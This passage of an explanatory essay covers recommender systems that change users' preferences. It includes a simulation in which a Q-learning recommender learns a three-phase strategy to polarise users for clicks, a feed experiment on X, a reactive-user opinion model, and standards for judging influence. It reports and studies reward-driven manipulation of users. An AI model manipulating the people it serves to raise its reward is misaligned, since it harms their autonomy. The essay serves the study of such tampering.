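With these numbers, showing even one right-wing post benefits the recommender only if the session is longer than 16 posts. Here, looking ahead helps the recommender polarise the user, whereas earlier it helped users steer the recommender.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a similar situation. Their recommender chose 30 posts per session from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, for five types of user ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Posts from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender had no built-in model of how opinions change and used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation.

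The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing her reactions to centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it showed her mainly right-wing posts, although she rarely clicked on them. In the second half, when she had become more partisan, it showed her mainly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same three phases on users it had not been trained on. Centrists could not be polarised in this simulation, and it showed them centrist posts.

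The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to tamper on its own, but the researchers had written the polarising effect into the simulated users. They based it on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, and they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. Tampering also earned about the same reward as a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten posts, then stuck with the source that had drawn the most clicks per post. Even so, the recommender learned to tamper each time they retrained it.

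Making recommenders short-sighted would not solve the problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows that a shorter horizon rules out slow forms of influence and removes the incentive for others, but can also make the recommender ignore the harm that influence does later. Clickbait gets clicks now but erodes users' trust in later recommendations, so only a recommender that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

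### Evidence from real platforms

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues provides evidence that a feed can change opinions. About seven weeks on the algorithmic feed made people who had been using the chronological one 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all questions on policy and current events, their answers moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party allegiance and their feelings towards the other party did not change significantly.

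Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and people keep following these accounts after the algorithm is off. This might also explain why an earlier study found no political effects from switching off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may simply react differently from those who had not.

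X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts, which may have changed their opinions as a side effect. The experiment does not establish tampering, because it did not test whether the new opinions made people easier to engage or whether the algorithm selected posts for that purpose.

It can also be hard to tell whether a recommender has created a taste or discovered one that users already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* studies a campaign of short videos, shown between 1 and 5 a.m., in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. The researchers conclude that many users already liked celebrity content and that the recommender had been showing them too little of it. But users would also have watched more celebrity content afterwards if the videos had given them a taste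 for it. A platform could not separate these explanations by tracking only total engagement. To help do so, the researchers looked at how readily users engaged with the content and how this varied with their earlier exposure.

### Users who resist drifting

Users who notice that a feed is changing them can ignore some of its recommendations. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model this with opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. Leaving out social influence for now, a user with original opinion $x_0$ and current opinion $x_k$ who receives a recommendation $u$ moves to

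$$x_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha x_0 + \beta x_k + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u & \text{if she clicks,} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha x_0 + \beta x_k}{\alpha+\beta} & \text{if she does not.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of her original opinion and $\beta$ is the weight of her current one. With $\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 0.1$, an original opinion of 0 and a recommendation of 1, one click moves her opinion to 0.5. If she keeps clicking, it settles at about 0.56. If she then skips two recommendations, it falls to 0.11 and then 0.02.

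A reactive user clicks with some probability and lowers that probability whenever her opinion has moved too far from where it began. Suppose she tolerates a drift of less than 0.3 and divides the probability by 1.2 each time she exceeds that limit. In this example, every click takes her past the limit and every skip brings her back within it. If she starts by clicking on everything, her probability of clicking falls to 16% after ten clicks. The rule never raises the probability, so it tends to zero.

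Her opinion is then safe, but she gets nothing from the platform. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh give her the utility

$$\lambda \times (\text{average benefit from clicking}) - (1-\lambda) \times (\text{final drift}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight she puts on enjoying content. If each click is worth 1, clicking on everything gives her $\lambda - 0.56(1-\lambda)$ in the long run, and the reactive rule gives her 0. The reactive rule is therefore better only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.36.

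She could do better still, because the formula counts only the drift at the end. If she clicked on 98 recommendations and skipped the last two, she would enjoy almost everything and finish with an opinion of 0.02. This depends on opinions reverting as soon as exposure stops. Gauthier and colleagues found no such reversion seven weeks after moving people off X's algorithmic feed, though those people were still following the accounts they had found through it.

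In the full model, other people's opinions also influence the user, with strength $\beta$, so recommendations affect her through them even if she never clicks. If everyone else starts at 0 and clicks on everything, their opinions settle at 0.56 and keep hers at about 0.11. Since she can no longer avoid all drift, the reactive rule is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.31.

The platform adapts only in a limited way. In one simulation, it showed all users the same recommendation, picking one at random every five steps and otherwise repeating the one with the highest click rate so far. When the recommendation happened to suit the reactive user, she drifted less and had less reason to cut back. But the other 99 users clicked on everything, so her refusals hardly affected what the platform chose.

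Mollabagher and Naghizadeh leave more responsive platforms to future work. Their equations suggest that if such a platform showed content at 0.5 instead of 1, the user in the example would settle at 0.28, just inside her limit of 0.3. The platform would have moved her opinion, and she would still click on everything.

### Which preferences should count

If a feed changes what someone wants, it is unclear which of her preferences should decide whether it has served her well. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would become a believer and want more if he saw one. Each one is worth −100 by his original preferences and 100 by a believer's. Suppose showing him none is worth 0, and a recommender shows him three.

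| Preferences used to judge all three | Total value |
|---|---|
| Those he had at the start | −300 |
| Those he had when each one appeared | +100 |
| Those he has at the end | +300 |

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks comes closest to the middle row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. It will convert Bob if it predicts that it will show him at least three items.

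Judging by initial preferences protects Bob, but it can trap people. If he were already a believer when the recommender learned his preferences, the recommender would keep him one, and would try to convert him again if he changed his mind. This standard can also lead a system to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

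Final preferences have the advantage of hindsight, since people often understand their interests better later. But a recommender judged by them can do anything to a user as long as she ends up approving of it. For example, converting Bob would count as a success after a single video.

Another option is to use the preferences a person would endorse if she were better informed or less biased. We could then object to Bob's conversion while still allowing him to learn. But somebody has to decide which preferences those are. She may never hold them, so asking her may not settle it, and a platform that decides for her has a stake in the answer.

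Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all and find a serious flaw in each. The most cautious standard allows a recommender to influence a user only if every version of her that could result would prefer that influence to the recommender doing nothing. This would protect Bob, but it often prevents the recommender from doing anything.

### Learning or manipulation

People sometimes want to be changed. Students want a teacher to change how they think, and people in therapy often want to change how they react. Someone may dislike jazz at first, listen to it for a month because a recommender keeps suggesting it, and be glad for the rest of her life. Her case could be numerically identical to Bob's, with an initial loss and then a gain from each recommendation. Carroll and colleagues point out that telling a different story about the same mathematical model can make the influence seem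 desirable, so the model may not be enough to identify the right standard.

Kasirzadeh and Evans test for tampering by comparing what a recommender learns to do with what it would have learned if its recommendations could not affect users' preferences. If the two differ in any situation, the recommender is exploiting its influence. The recommender in their simulation fails because it shows right-wing posts to left-wing users, which it would otherwise have had no reason to do. A good music teacher would also fail, since she chooses pieces partly to train her pupil's ear. The test detects planned influence, whether it serves the user or the platform.

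It matters, then, whether the user agreed to the change, but her agreement can also change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or make her first request pointless. Trattner's proposed month-long pause on unwanted topics is a compromise between these options, because the user can decide again when it ends.
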